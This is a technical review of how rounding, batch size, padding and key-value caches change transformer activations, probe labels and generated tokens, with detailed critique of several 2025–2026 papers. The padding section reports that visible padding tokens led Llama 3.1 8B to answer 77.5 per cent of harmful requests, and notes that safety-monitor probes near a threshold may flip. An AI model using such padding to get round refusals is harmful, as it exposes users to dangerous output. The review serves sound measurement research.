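Their tables also compare the variation in accuracy between settings with a "sample-level" standard deviation, which is about 0.44 on one benchmark. This figure measures the spread of right and wrong answers under a single setting, so with the model's accuracy of 73 per cent, it would be about 0.44 even if no answer ever changed. The flip rate, which is the share of answers that change between settings, is better evidence of instability.

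### Why the next token is more fragile

At the last prompt token, changing the batch size in bfloat16 flipped 0.14 per cent of probe labels but changed the model's next token for 2.1 per cent of texts. Both results come from the same activations. Khatri attributes the difference to the margin of each decision. A probe compares one score with one boundary, and most reviews or messages fall well to one side of it. A language model picks the highest of more than 100,000 logits, and the top two are often nearly equal.

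In an example from Yuan and colleagues, two bfloat16 runs of a model favoured different words. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In the other, "have" led by 46.65 per cent to 46.64. The first run's lead of almost six percentage points corresponds to a difference of only 0.125 between the logits. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers from 16 to 32 are also 0.125 apart, so the two logits were probably one rounding step apart in the first run and tied, or nearly tied, in the second.

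Larger experiments confirm that the top token changes where the top two logits are nearly tied. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared single texts with batches of 32 in float16, the top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions. At all 62, the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart, as they were at only 4.3 per cent of positions overall.

In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 100 maths problems in both bfloat16 and float16. The outputs differed on 59 problems. In 30 of those, the top two logits were exactly equal at the point where the outputs split. At comparable points in outputs that agreed, the median gap between the top two logits was 5.9. The error that had built up over the model's 22 layers did not predict which tokens would change. A changed token is therefore evidence of a near-tie,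 but not necessarily of an unusually large change in the activations.

Small errors can also leave the highest output in place, even when the top two are close, if they affect both in the same way. In *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025), a formula predicted that batching would change which output was highest in 1.36 per cent of bfloat16 multiplications. This didn't happen in any of 10,000 trials, and the errors in different outputs were correlated. But these were single multiplications of random matrices, so the experiment doesn't show how often tokens change in a trained model.

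### Limits of the probe study

Batches of 4 to 16 are small compared with those in many deployed systems, which may use different kernels. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the typical change in the gap between the top two logits varied by only about 3 per cent for batches between 2 and 64, which is somewhat reassuring, but they tested this on only one small model.

The two tasks are also easy. Harder tasks put more examples near the boundary, and Khatri's study shows a sign of this, where accuracy at generated tokens changed by an average of 0.36 percentage points on film reviews and 0.20 on spam, the easier task. Safety monitors often use a strict threshold to avoid false alarms, and many of the difficult cases may be close to it.

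Khatri trained each probe with only one random seed. A probe trained with another seed would also label some examples differently, and nobody has measured how that effect compares in size with the effect of rounding. A second run of the whole probe experiment reproduced every accuracy score, but it used the same seed and the same stored activations.

The mixed hardware is a smaller concern because comparisons on a single type of processor support the same conclusions, though the study can't isolate the effect of changing processors. The flip rates cover fewer cases than the accuracy results because they include only final-layer probes trained in float32. For middle-layer probes, the study reports how much accuracy changed but not how many labels changed.

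### Experiments on generated text

Many more experiments have compared outputs than activations. Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, using greedy decoding to generate 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then differed on Feynman's birthplace, with 992 runs continuing with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

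With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical. This is good evidence that changing batch shapes caused the differences, because the prompt, model and decoding rule stayed the same. The experiment is much weaker evidence of how often outputs differ, since it used only one prompt.

Yuan and colleagues tested more models and tasks. They ran four models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on five sets of maths and programming problems. Two were reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering, and two were ordinary models. For each numerical format, they used 12 combinations of two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and batches of 8, 16 or 32.

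The largest effect was on AIME'24, a set of 30 difficult maths problems. With greedy decoding, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 settings in bfloat16, 5.74 in float16 and zero in float32. Yuan and colleagues describe this in their abstract as "up to 9% variation", but it is a standard deviation, so the difference between the best and worst settings was larger. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so a few changed answers can produce a standard deviation this large.

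On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy in bfloat16 had a standard deviation of only about 1 point, even though the text of the solutions differed between settings for more than 90 per cent of the problems. In float32, 2.2 per cent of the solutions still differed. The complete agreement that Khatri found in float32 may therefore depend on generating only 20 tokens and keeping the processor fixed. Yuan and colleagues allowed the reasoning models up to 32,768 tokens, so there were many more chances for rounding to change the choice between two nearly tied tokens.

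These experiments provide limited evidence about activations. If two runs generate different tokens, their logits must have differed, but runs with different activations can still generate the same tokens. In Khatri's bfloat16 runs, changing the batch size altered nearly every vector at the last prompt token, yet the next token stayed the same for about 98 per cent of texts.

Experiments that compare only outputs also can't show where in the model a difference arose. In some cases, much of it may arise after the last activation a researcher would record. When the top two logits were less than 0.001 apart, Du and colleagues recalculated only the logits in float32, using the final residual stream as the model had computed it. On one type of processor, this raised the share of identical bfloat16 and float16 outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points, depending on the model. The benefit disappeared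 for batches of 8 or more, where errors from earlier layers dominated.

### Nearest neighbours, sparse features and circuits

Small numerical errors change few of a linear probe's predictions because most examples are far from its boundary. Other methods use many more comparisons or cutoffs, and some of those are likely to be close enough for a small error to change the outcome.

Nearest-neighbour methods compare an activation with the most similar ones in a collection. Khatri found each text's ten nearest neighbours in two runs and divided the number of neighbours in both lists by the number in either list. When the batch size changed, the average at the prompt was 0.95 in bfloat16 and 0.99 in float16. Replacing one neighbour out of ten gives 9/11, or 0.82, so the average would be 0.95 if about a quarter of the texts had one neighbour replaced. At generated token 20, the bfloat16 average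 fell to 0.45, largely because many of the texts had diverged. These results show that neighbour lists are less stable than probe labels, but not how often a nearest-neighbour classifier would change its answer, since one replaced neighbour may not affect the majority.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents an activation as a combination of a few features out of thousands. In one type, JumpReLU, each feature has a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and the feature's score falls from 1.002 to 0.998, its value drops from 1.002 to 0. Another type, TopK, keeps only the highest scores, so a feature can switch off because another feature's score rose slightly.

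In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), paraphrasing a text switched off 61.8 per cent of the JumpReLU features closest to their thresholds but only 1.5 per cent of those furthest away. These rates don't apply to rounding, because paraphrasing changes the tokens the model receives.

*How Small Can We Go?* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. It describes experiments that compressed stored activations and passed them through an autoencoder trained on the float32 originals. More precise storage formats produced features closer to the original ones. Ranking the formats by how much they changed the activations gave nearly the same order, so the autoencoder did not appear to respond to rounding in any special way. But the overall match can be close even when individual features switch on or off, because the TopK features nearest the cutoff are the weakest active ones.

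Training a new autoencoder gave very different results. Rounding GPT-2's stored activations to float16 before training preserved only 60.6 per cent of the original features, but changing one value in a million by the smallest possible float32 step preserved only 70.5 per cent. Most of the loss therefore occurs with even a tiny change to the training data. A researcher who finds different features after recording activations in another format should first check how much two autoencoders differ without that change.

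Both sets of experiments changed the precision of the data rather than the batch size. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) also kept the autoencoder fixed, but it rounded the models' weights, which changes the models themselves. No published experiment appears to have changed only the batch size and counted how many features of a fixed autoencoder switched on or off.

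There also appears to be no direct test for circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together produce a particular behavior. Researchers often score every connection and keep the highest-scoring ones, so rounding could change which connections near the cutoff are kept. The effect may be hard to detect because circuits already vary for other reasons. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a finding by Méloux and colleagues that a common gradient-based scoring method can give substantially different circuits across runs on the same dataset.

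Methods that use gradients have another source of variation. Thinking Machines notes that the gradient calculation in FlashAttention often adds numbers in whatever order the processor's cores finish, so two runs with the same batch can differ. To isolate the effect of batch size, a researcher would have to repeat the analysis several times at each size and check whether circuits differ more between batch sizes than between runs at the same size.

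## Experiments on padding and attention masks

Khatri padded every text to 128 tokens, so the probe experiments can't show the effect of changing the amount of padding. Kasa and colleagues varied it, along with batch size, number format and several other settings, but they measured labels and scores, not activations. In their experiments, padding changed more labels than any other single setting.

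### One setting at a time

The 180 classifiers come from four designs, three sizes, five datasets and three random seeds. Two designs use BERT. One adds an ordinary classification layer, and the other fills in a hidden label token. The other two designs use GPT-2. One predicts a label token after the text, and the other is fully generative. The three sizes have 1, 6 and 12 layers, and all models started from random weights. The datasets contain film reviews, news articles and short texts that express emotions.

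Kasa and colleagues changed one setting at a time from a reference run, which used float32 on a graphics processor and padded every text to the same fixed width. Repeating an identical run always gave identical bits, so any difference must come from the changed setting. They left 22 models that did little better than guessing out of their overall averages. A classifier that gives every text the same label would show no label changes, so including it would make any setting look harmless.

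### Padded width and position indices

The padding experiment compared padding to the fixed width with dynamic padding, which pads each text only to the length of the longest text in its batch. Each batch contained the same texts in both cases.

| Model | Padding side | Type of position | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, trained from scratch | Left | Learned absolute | 35,591 of 176,778 (20.1%) |
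| GPT-2, pretrained | Left | Learned absolute | 11,780 of 29,463 (40.0%) |
| BERT, trained from scratch | Right | Learned absolute | 0 of 176,778 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, pretrained | Left | Rotary | 0 of 29,463 |
| ModernBERT, pretrained | Right | Rotary | 0 of 29,463 |

The GPT-2 classifiers numbered positions by column, so a change of width gave every real token a new index.

Qwen3 is the more useful of the two rotary controls. It has left padding, like GPT-2, but none of its labels changed, so left padding alone can't be the cause. ModernBERT is less useful because right padding would not have shifted its tokens under either type of position encoding. The models in the table also differ in size, training data and training method, so these results don't prove that the position indices are responsible.

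To test that directly, Kasa and colleagues changed the numbering within the same models. When GPT-2 classifiers trained with column numbering counted only the real tokens, the average share of changed labels fell to zero, from about 16 per cent in one GPT-2 design and 17 per cent in the other. They then trained new GPT-2 classifiers with real-token numbering, and a change of width altered none of 25,986 labels. When they switched these models to column numbering, 5,769 labels changed, or 22 per cent. This second result matters because a faulty test that ran the same padding twice would also have found no changes in the first.

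The first of these interventions is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model trained with column numbering has never learned to use the new indices. Its accuracy fell by up to 9.9 percentage points. In the pretrained GPT-2 models, the switch reduced the number of changed labels from 11,780 to 1, but 5 of the 15 models began to give every text the same label. The classifiers trained with real-token numbering don't have this problem, since their average accuracy stayed within about a third of a percentage point of the average for ordinarily trained classifiers.

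The pretrained GPT-2 in the table is the 124-million-parameter version, which many interpretability studies use. Its 40 per cent figure is uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 21 to 54) because it comes from only five datasets. But the direction is clear, and the changed indices would affect a probe at any depth.

### Confident labels, scores and rankings

Padding that shifts the position indices can change even confident labels, unlike rounding. When the top two logits differed by at least 4, making one label at least about 55 times as probable as the other, changing the padding altered 51 of 46,006 labels in two-class tasks and 312 of 74,745 in tasks with more classes. At the same margins, reducing precision and moving to a quantised model on an ordinary processor altered no labels in 3.65 million comparisons. Rechecking only the close decisions would therefore miss some padding errors.

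Counting changed labels also misses much of the change in scores. Among GPT-2 predictions whose label stayed the same when the padding changed, the average total variation was 0.07 in the small models and 0.14 in the large ones. Padding also replaced an average of 32 per cent of the texts in the top 1 per cent for a class across the tested classifiers. Interpretability researchers often read the texts that score highest on a probe or feature. No one has run the same test on those rankings, but the classifier results show that a ranking can change much more than the labels do.

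Switching between dynamic and fixed-width padding has less effect in larger batches. A batch of 256 texts probably contains one close to the fixed width, so both methods produce similar arrays. In float32, the switch changed 19 of 192 GPT-2 labels in batches of 8 and 3 of 192 in batches of 256. Varying the batch size under dynamic padding therefore also varies the padded width. In left-padded GPT-2 with positions numbered by column, a change in width also changes the position numbers of the real tokens.

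### Batch size, neighbours and quantisation

With the padded width fixed, batch size had almost no effect in float32. The label stayed the same in all 226,104 comparisons, and no probability changed by more than 0.001 percentage points. In bfloat16, one prediction's probabilities changed by 56.7 percentage points.

That figure is the largest single movement, not a typical one, and Kasa and colleagues describe it slightly inconsistently. They place it in the group with the widest margins and say that no label there changed, but they also report that 0.18 per cent of labels changed at margins of 0.25 or more. If the label did stay the same, the task must have had at least three classes, because with two the top class can lose at most 50 percentage points and still win. The general pattern matches Khatri's. Labels changed in 30.6 per cent of cases with a margin below 0.01 and became steadily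 more stable as the margin grew.

Longer texts made the rounding errors larger. For 256 film reviews, Kasa and colleagues cut each text to between 32 and 256 real tokens, kept the padded width at 256 and compared batch sizes of 1 and 32 in bfloat16. The largest change in a logit rose from 0.41 to 1.53. The number of changed labels rose from 2 to 7, which is too few to estimate a rate. The larger errors are expected because the fully generative GPT-2 classifier they used adds up an error for every token.

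Replacing the other texts in a batch did not change a text's results, which matched bit for bit in 1,080 comparisons on a graphics processor with the same array shape. Moving a text to a different row of the batch changed its logits by about 0.00001, because the row can affect the order in which the processor adds numbers, but no label changed. Shuffling a dataset and recording it again may therefore give slightly different values, even with the same batch size and padding.

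Quantisation did let the other texts in a batch affect the output for a given text. Kasa and colleagues ran the classifiers with 8-bit integers on an ordinary processor, using software that sets the scale from the largest activation in the batch. Changing only the other texts altered 8 of 384 GPT-2 labels in batches of 8 and 14 of 384 in batches of 256, and moved one logit by 1.32. BERT was much more stable, with at most one changed label in 192 under any setting. Fixing the scale in advance made the results identical again, whatever the other texts were.

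Another control kept the additions in float32 and varied only the source of the scale. It reproduced the effect, which is strong evidence that the shared scale is the cause.

With the same kind of quantisation on two Android phones, changing the neighbouring texts shifted the probabilities of all 64 test texts. On the phones' main processors, this changed no labels, and the largest total variation was 0.0048.

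### Reading the wrong column

Some apparent padding effects come from the code that reads the output. If a text has three real tokens followed by two padding tokens, `output[:, -1]` selects the last column, which is padding. With left padding, the same expression would select the last real token.

Averaging can fail in a similar way. If one entry of the residual stream is 2, 4 and 6 at the real tokens and 9 at each of two fillers, its average is 4 over the real tokens but 6 over all five columns. With two more fillers, the average over all columns rises to about 6.9. The activations at the real tokens are the same in each case, so the change comes from including the fillers in the average.

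Kasa and colleagues tested these mistakes on 64 texts. When the code used the attention mask to find the right token, or averaged over real tokens only, rearranging the batch changed no labels. The faulty rules gave these results:

| Rule for reading the result | Model | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Always read the last column | BERT | 3 of 64 |
| Average over all columns, including padding | GPT-2 | 28 of 64 |
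| Add up all columns, including padding | GPT-2 | 28 of 64 |
| Always read the first column, with padding moved from one side to the other | GPT-2 | 64 of 64 |

A probe that reads the wrong column has the same fault, and it can't be detected from the model's logits because the model still computes them correctly. Correcting the position indices doesn't fix it either.

A common formula for the position of the last real token, the number of real tokens minus 1, works only with right padding. Counting columns from 0, it gives column 2 for the mask 1 1 1 0 0, which is correct. It also gives column 2 for 0 0 1 1 1, but that is the first real token. Taking the last column where the mask is 1 works for both masks.

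Researchers can easily get the padding side wrong without noticing. Optimox (2024), a GitHub user testing different padding lengths, was surprised to find that the Gemma tokeniser pads on the left and that the side affected the final predictions far more than the length did. Different parts of one library can also use different sides. A 2026 change to Hugging Face's Transformers, *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline*, makes the text-generation pipeline pad on the left for models such as Qwen3, while the usual tokeniser default is the right. A researcher who calls the tokeniser and model directly may therefore pad the input differently from the pipeline.

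Neither left nor right padding is better in itself. In *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks*, Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on a collection of language tasks, once with left padding and once with right. The average scores differed by at most half a point. They trained a separate model for each side, so the result doesn't show that a single trained model would give the same labels with either padding.

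### Padding that the model can see

Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, studied the effect of an incorrect attention mask. They put up to 128 padding tokens in front of each prompt and deliberately marked them as real tokens. This imitates a programming error, such as leaving out the mask, so their results don't describe correctly masked padding.

A formula in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), a paper on in-context learning, helps to explain what visible padding does to one attention head. Let Z be the sum of the exponentials of the scores at the real tokens, and let Zₚ be the same sum over the padding. The padding then receives a share

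ρ = Zₚ / (Z + Zₚ)

of the head's attention. If y is the head's output without padding and u is the weighted average of the padding tokens' values, the new output is

y′ = (1 − ρ)y + ρu.

Suppose Z is 8 and each padding token adds only 0.1 to Zₚ. One padding token then receives about 1 per cent of the attention, 8 receive 9 per cent and 128 receive 62 per cent. A head that gives padding low scores can therefore be almost unaffected by a few padding tokens and badly affected by many. In a model with a causal mask, only padding that comes before a token can affect it, so padding on the right has no effect on the real tokens, even without an attention mask.

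Himelstein and colleagues tested ten chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. They ran 128 ordinary instructions with and without padding. At every layer, they computed the cosine similarity between the two activations, then averaged over layers and texts. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1.

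The similarity fell sharply in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Qwen 1.8B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. It stayed higher in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and the two Gemma models. Himelstein and colleagues suggest that newer Llama models and larger Qwen models are less affected by visible padding. The results fit that explanation, but the ten models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

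They also measured how well the activations of 128 harmful requests separated from those of 128 harmless ones. They used the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. The score fell slightly in most models but showed no clear trend as padding increased.

An existing probe may fail even if the separation stays stable. If padding added the same vector d to every activation, the distances between points and the silhouette score would stay the same. But the score of a linear probe with weights w, trained without padding, would shift by w·d for every text, which could push all of them to one side of the boundary. The actual change was probably less uniform. Researchers usually compute the refusal direction as the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations, so it would stay the same if both averages moved by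 d. Instead, its similarity to the original direction followed much the same pattern as the similarity between the padded and original activations.

Activations can also stay similar on average while the model's behaviour changes in important ways. Llama 3.1 8B was among the models whose activations changed less, and it refused most harmful requests with fewer than 32 padding tokens. With 128, it gave harmful answers to 77.5 per cent of them, as judged by another language model. Llama 2 7B failed with far fewer padding tokens. When asked whether it was human, it answered normally with up to 4, gave an empty answer with 8 and produced gibberish with 16.

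### Correctly masked padding in pretrained models

These results don't contradict the stability of Qwen3 in the experiments by Kasa and colleagues. In those experiments, the mask kept the real tokens from attending to the padding, and labels changed only when the position indices shifted in a model with learned absolute positions. The ten chat models use rotary positions, for which a shift of all the indices cancels out. In the experiments on these models, the real tokens attended to padding that the mask should have blocked.

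Neither study measured how correctly masked padding affects the activations of a pretrained language model. One mostly tested small classifiers trained from scratch and reported only labels for its pretrained controls, so a zero in that table doesn't mean the activations were identical. The other study recorded activations but used the wrong mask. No published experiment appears to have compared a large pretrained transformer's activations at the real tokens when the same texts are padded to several widths with the right mask and positions.

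The closest result for a modern model comes from *Factorized Context Attention* (2026), which describes a method for reading long texts in blocks. Qwen3 4B answered 225 multiple-choice questions about novels in bfloat16, first one sequence at a time and then in batches of eight with masked padding. Each sequence kept its own position indices. The answer scores changed by a median of 0.25 and a maximum of 1.75. Five or six answers changed, depending on how the method chose the answer. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart at the size of these scores, so the median change was only two rounding steps. But padding and batch size changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and it provides little evidence about earlier layers.

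Kasa and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on a small classifier without position encoding. When they changed the padded width for 256 texts in float32, no label changed and no logit moved by more than 0.000008. Together with the Qwen3 controls, this result makes it likely that correctly masked padding changes a rotary model's activations only by rounding, apart from the rotated queries and keys. The rounding errors would be much larger in bfloat16.

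Software faults can break this expectation for particular amounts of padding. In a bug report on Hugging Face, atbolsh describes a Gemma 4 model that gave corrupted logits when a multimodal prompt had exactly 7 padding tokens on the left, but worked correctly with neighbouring amounts. This is one user's report, but it shows why testing only one amount of padding can be misleading.

Some newer models also contain layers that the attention mask doesn't cover. Kim and Park (2026), in *MaBERT*, combined attention with Mamba layers, which read the tokens in order and update a running state that padding can change. These layers also mix neighbouring tokens, so even padding at the end can alter the last real tokens, and the next attention layer can spread the error to the rest of the text.

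Kim and Park prevented this by setting the padding vectors to zero before each Mamba step and again at the end of the layer. They then ran the same sentences with increasing amounts of padding and compared the final-layer activations with those from unpadded runs. Without the extra masking, the activations drifted further as the padding grew. The masking made this drift much smaller. Masking at the end of the layer helped more than masking before the Mamba step, and using both worked best. They tested only their own model, but anyone recording from a model that mixes attention and Mamba layers has to check that the software masks padding in both kinds of layer.

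## Comparisons of runs with and without a key-value cache

A key-value cache changes how many tokens the model processes in each pass, so a hook records different sets of vectors with and without it, even if the model computes the same values. Suppose a model reads a prompt of 10 tokens and generates 5 more. If the tokens are numbered from 1 to 15, a hook on one layer records vectors for these tokens:

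| Pass | With cache | Without cache | Token the pass produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–10 | 1–10 | 11 |
| 2 | 11 | 1–11 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 1–12 | 13 |
| 4 | 13 | 1–13 | 14 |
| 5 | 14 | 1–14 | 15 |
| Vectors recorded | 14 | 60 | |

Neither run processes token 15, because the model produces it in the last pass. Recording its activations takes one more pass.

If the hook adds each output to a list and the researcher then joins the list, the cached run gives one vector per token, in order. The uncached run gives five vectors for each prompt token, four for token 11, and one fewer for each later token, down to one for token 14. Prompt tokens then make up 83 per cent of the vectors, compared with 71 per cent in the cached run, which shifts any average. The duplicates can also make a probe look too accurate, because a random split may put copies of the same token in both the training set and the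 test set.

If the hook stores its output under a fixed name, each pass overwrites the one before. This works well without a cache, because the last pass covers all 14 tokens, but with a cache only the record for token 14 remains.

Misaligned records are harder to notice. In both runs, `output[:, -1]` selects the newest token and gives five vectors, for tokens 10 to 14. The generated tokens are 11 to 15, so a script can pair the five vectors with the five generated tokens without raising an error. Each vector is then matched with the token the model predicted from it, not the token the model was processing. This is correct for studying what the model is about to write, but off by one for studying how it responds to what it has written. `output[:, 0]` is worse because it selects token 1 on every pass of an uncached run, but tokens 1, 11, 12, 13 and 14 over the passes of a cached run.

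### Feeding both runs the same tokens

In exact arithmetic, a token's vectors are the same with and without the cache. Rounding can still make them differ, because prefill and decoding use different kinds of multiplication. *HAWK* (2026), a paper on serving language models, explains that prefill mostly multiplies matrices by matrices, while decoding a single text multiplies matrices by one vector at a time.

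To measure this effect, a researcher has to feed both runs the same tokens. The usual method is teacher forcing, which feeds the model each next token from a finished text, whatever the model would have chosen. *Voltic* (2026), a paper on recurrent memory, describes a check of this kind that compares cached logits with those from a pass over the complete sequence, at 64 positions after each prompt.

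If each run continues with its own tokens instead, a single near-tie between candidate tokens can make the texts diverge, and every later comparison is then between different inputs. If rounding changed 1 per cent of tokens, about 72 per cent of texts would differ somewhere in their first 128 tokens.

The effect on averages can be large. Many studies compare two sets of next-token probabilities, p and q, with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

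KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The KL divergence between the two runs' next-token distributions is zero if the distributions are the same. If one run gives "apples" a probability close to 1 and the other, now in the middle of a different sentence, gives it 0.00002, the divergence is about 10.8 nats. Rounding caused the first difference in tokens, but a divergence that large mostly measures the difference between the two texts.

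*ParaTTT* (2026) gives an idea of how much results differ when the tokens are the same. It reports results for Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent model that keeps a running state instead of a key-value cache. In bfloat16, processing a text in chunks gave the same top prediction as processing it one token at a time for 99.0 to 99.3 per cent of tokens.

### Two papers that seem to disagree

Two 2026 papers reach opposite conclusions about transformers. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared cached and uncached runs of LLaMA-2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B in float16. It used 700 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, three decoding methods and five random seeds, and each run generated up to 128 tokens. The cached and uncached texts differed in all 31,500 pairs. The average KL divergence was between 10.7 and 12.8, depending on the model and the decoding method.

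Chodavarapu and Xu then tried to find where in the model the difference was stored. For the 600 problems with the largest divergence, they copied the residual stream from the cached run into the uncached run at the first decoding step. Copying one layer at a time removed almost none of the divergence (median −0.019 per cent). Copying every layer increased it by 3 to 5 per cent on average. They conclude by elimination that the difference must be in the cache, and leave a direct test, swapping the cached keys and values, to future work.

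Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, argue that the cache contains no information of its own. They ran six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters on an Apple M3 Max, mostly in bfloat16. During one pass over a 24-token text, they saved the residual stream entering each layer and that layer's keys and values. They then recomputed the keys and values from the saved stream. In every layer with ordinary attention, the recomputed keys and values matched the saved ones exactly. Repeating the test in float16 and float32 gave the same result.

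These two results are compatible, because Qasim and colleagues repeated a calculation instead of comparing two runs. Both versions of the keys and values started from the same saved stream, including any rounding errors the pass had made. The same vectors, multiplied by the same weights in the same order, have to give the same bits. The test shows that a researcher who has saved the stream at a layer's input can compute that layer's keys and values later, but it can't show whether a second run with different array shapes would have produced the same stream.

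The patching results are also consistent with each other. Qasim and colleagues ran "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What language is spoken in France?" through a small model and replaced the second question's residual stream with the first's. The model answered "Canberra" whichever layer they chose, with a KL divergence of zero, because replacing the whole stream left nothing of the second question. Chodavarapu and Xu replaced the stream at a single decoding step. In an uncached run, the next pass recomputes every position from the tokens, so the copied vectors are lost unless they have already changed the chosen token. Their patch would therefore have had little effect over 32 steps, whatever caused the difference.

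### Why the disagreement doesn't fully go away

Qasim and colleagues also had each of the six models generate 30 tokens with a cache and 30 by processing the whole text again at every step. All six pairs of texts were identical. This contradicts a finding that every pair differs, especially since bfloat16 rounds more coarsely than float16.

The test used one prompt ("Explain why the sky is blue in simple terms.") and 180 tokens in total. If rounding changed about 1 per cent of tokens, independently of each other, the test would still have roughly a one-in-six chance of showing no change. So the result is weak evidence against a small effect, though it is strong evidence against one that changes nearly every text at the start.

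Chodavarapu and Xu's own control experiment suggests a small effect too. They reran 600 problems per model for 32 decoding steps in both float16 and float32:

| Model | KL, main experiment (float16, greedy) | KL, control (float16) | KL, control (float32) | Flip rate, control (float16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 10.68 | 0.113 | 0.000000028 | 1.15% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.46 | 0.122 | 0.000000025 | 1.14% |
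| Gemma 2 2B | 12.66 | 0.112 | 0.000000028 | 1.03% |

No token changed in float32, which is good evidence that rounding caused the differences in the control. But the float16 divergence in the control is about a hundredth of that in the main experiment, which used the same models, benchmark and number format. Even if the flip rate counts individual tokens, at most 37 per cent of the control's texts could contain a change. The main experiment's longer runs can't explain the gap, because its median pair had already diverged at the first step compared.

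The main experiment also showed other differences too large to be explained by rounding. At an early decoding step, the cosine similarity between cached and uncached activations after Mistral's first layer was 0.015, which means the two vectors were almost at right angles. When Du and colleagues compared TinyLlama's activations in bfloat16 and float16 at the first generated token, the similarity was at least 0.99992 in all 22 layers. In their own test of float16 dot products, Chodavarapu and Xu found an average error of only 0.036 per cent.

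The KL divergence also suggests that the two runs were continuing different texts. LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a uniform guess would have a divergence from the cached run of at most 10.4. The uncached run averaged 10.68 under greedy decoding, so it predicted the cached run's next token worse than a uniform guess would have. Different texts can produce such values, and Chodavarapu and Xu's description suggests that each run continued with its own tokens.

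Different texts don't explain why the runs split so early, though. A programming error that gave the uncached run only the newest token, instead of the whole text, would explain it. The two runs' activations would then have little in common. They could also differ sharply after the first layer or so, because many models build up an unusually long vector at the first position of a text, which the lone token would occupy. The uncached run would also no longer have the problem in its input, which fits its lower accuracy in eight of the nine conditions (for example, 2.0 against 6.6 per cent for Mistral under greedy decoding). Chodavarapu and Xu attribute this gap to a systematic effect of float16, but rounding errors should raise accuracy about as often as they lower it. The programming error is a guess, and the float32 control can't have contained it, because its two runs agreed almost exactly.

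The control is therefore more credible than the headline result. Together with the Gated DeltaNet comparison, it suggests that using a cache changes roughly one token in a hundred in 16-bit formats, although the two experiments used different formats and kinds of model. Neither experiment reliably measures how much the activations change, and no published experiment appears to have measured this layer by layer in a large transformer with the same tokens in both runs.

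Du and colleagues swapped caches directly, but between number formats. At the steps where TinyLlama's bfloat16 and float16 outputs first differed, giving one run the other's cache changed its token to the other run's token in 36 to 48 per cent of cases. They also recomputed each of the 59 splits from the tokens alone, without the old cache. The two formats then agreed in 25 cases, so rounding errors stored in a cache can decide a near-tie many tokens later. In the other 34, the current step's arithmetic was enough to produce the split.

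### Caches with the wrong contents

Some differences would remain even in exact arithmetic, because the new tokens attend to the wrong keys and values. The simplest case is a script that reuses one cache object between prompts, so that the cache still holds 10 tokens from an earlier prompt when the researcher runs a new text of 8. The new tokens also attend to the 10 old ones, and the software may number the new tokens from 10 instead of 0. The weights are unchanged and the hook works correctly, but it records the model's response to a longer text. The error is visible in the attention weights, which have 18 columns for an 8-token input.

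Geng, Gao and colleagues (*RelayCaching*, 2026) ran a control that shows how wrong such entries can be. They replaced a passage with random tokens and compared the resulting keys and values with the correct ones. The cosine similarity of the values was close to zero.

A cache can also hold the right tokens with the wrong position indices. In models with rotary position embeddings, a wrong index changes the cached keys but not the values. Qasim and colleagues found that the recomputed values matched exactly but the keys didn't in the 29 layers of Gemma 3 4B that use sliding-window attention, where each token attends only to a limited number of recent ones. They explain that these layers count positions from the start of the window, while their formula counted from the start of the text.

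That explanation doesn't fit their test, because Gemma 3's window holds 1,024 tokens and the text had 24, so both counts would start at the same place. A more likely cause is that Gemma 3 rotates keys by different angles in its sliding-window layers than in its other layers. When they ran the whole model with recomputed keys and values, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test with four options, fell from 49.2 to 25.0 per cent, which is what guessing would give. The recomputation also left out the window's mask, so the fall can't be attributed to positions alone.

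Some software deletes old entries from the cache to save memory. Qasim and colleagues tested five such methods on two small Qwen2.5 models with 512-token contexts. Even when a method kept the entries for 384 of the 512 tokens, only 6 to 28 per cent of the next 50 generated tokens matched those from a full cache. This position-by-position comparison exaggerates the damage, because one early change can make all the later tokens count as wrong.

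Perplexity is a fairer measure, because it scores the model's predictions on a fixed text. A perplexity of 26 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 26 equally likely tokens. For SmolLM2 135M, perplexity rose from 26.5 with the full cache to 38.2 with only the last 128 tokens, and to 135.4 with only the last 32. Truncating the cache therefore made the model's predictions worse, at least with windows this short.

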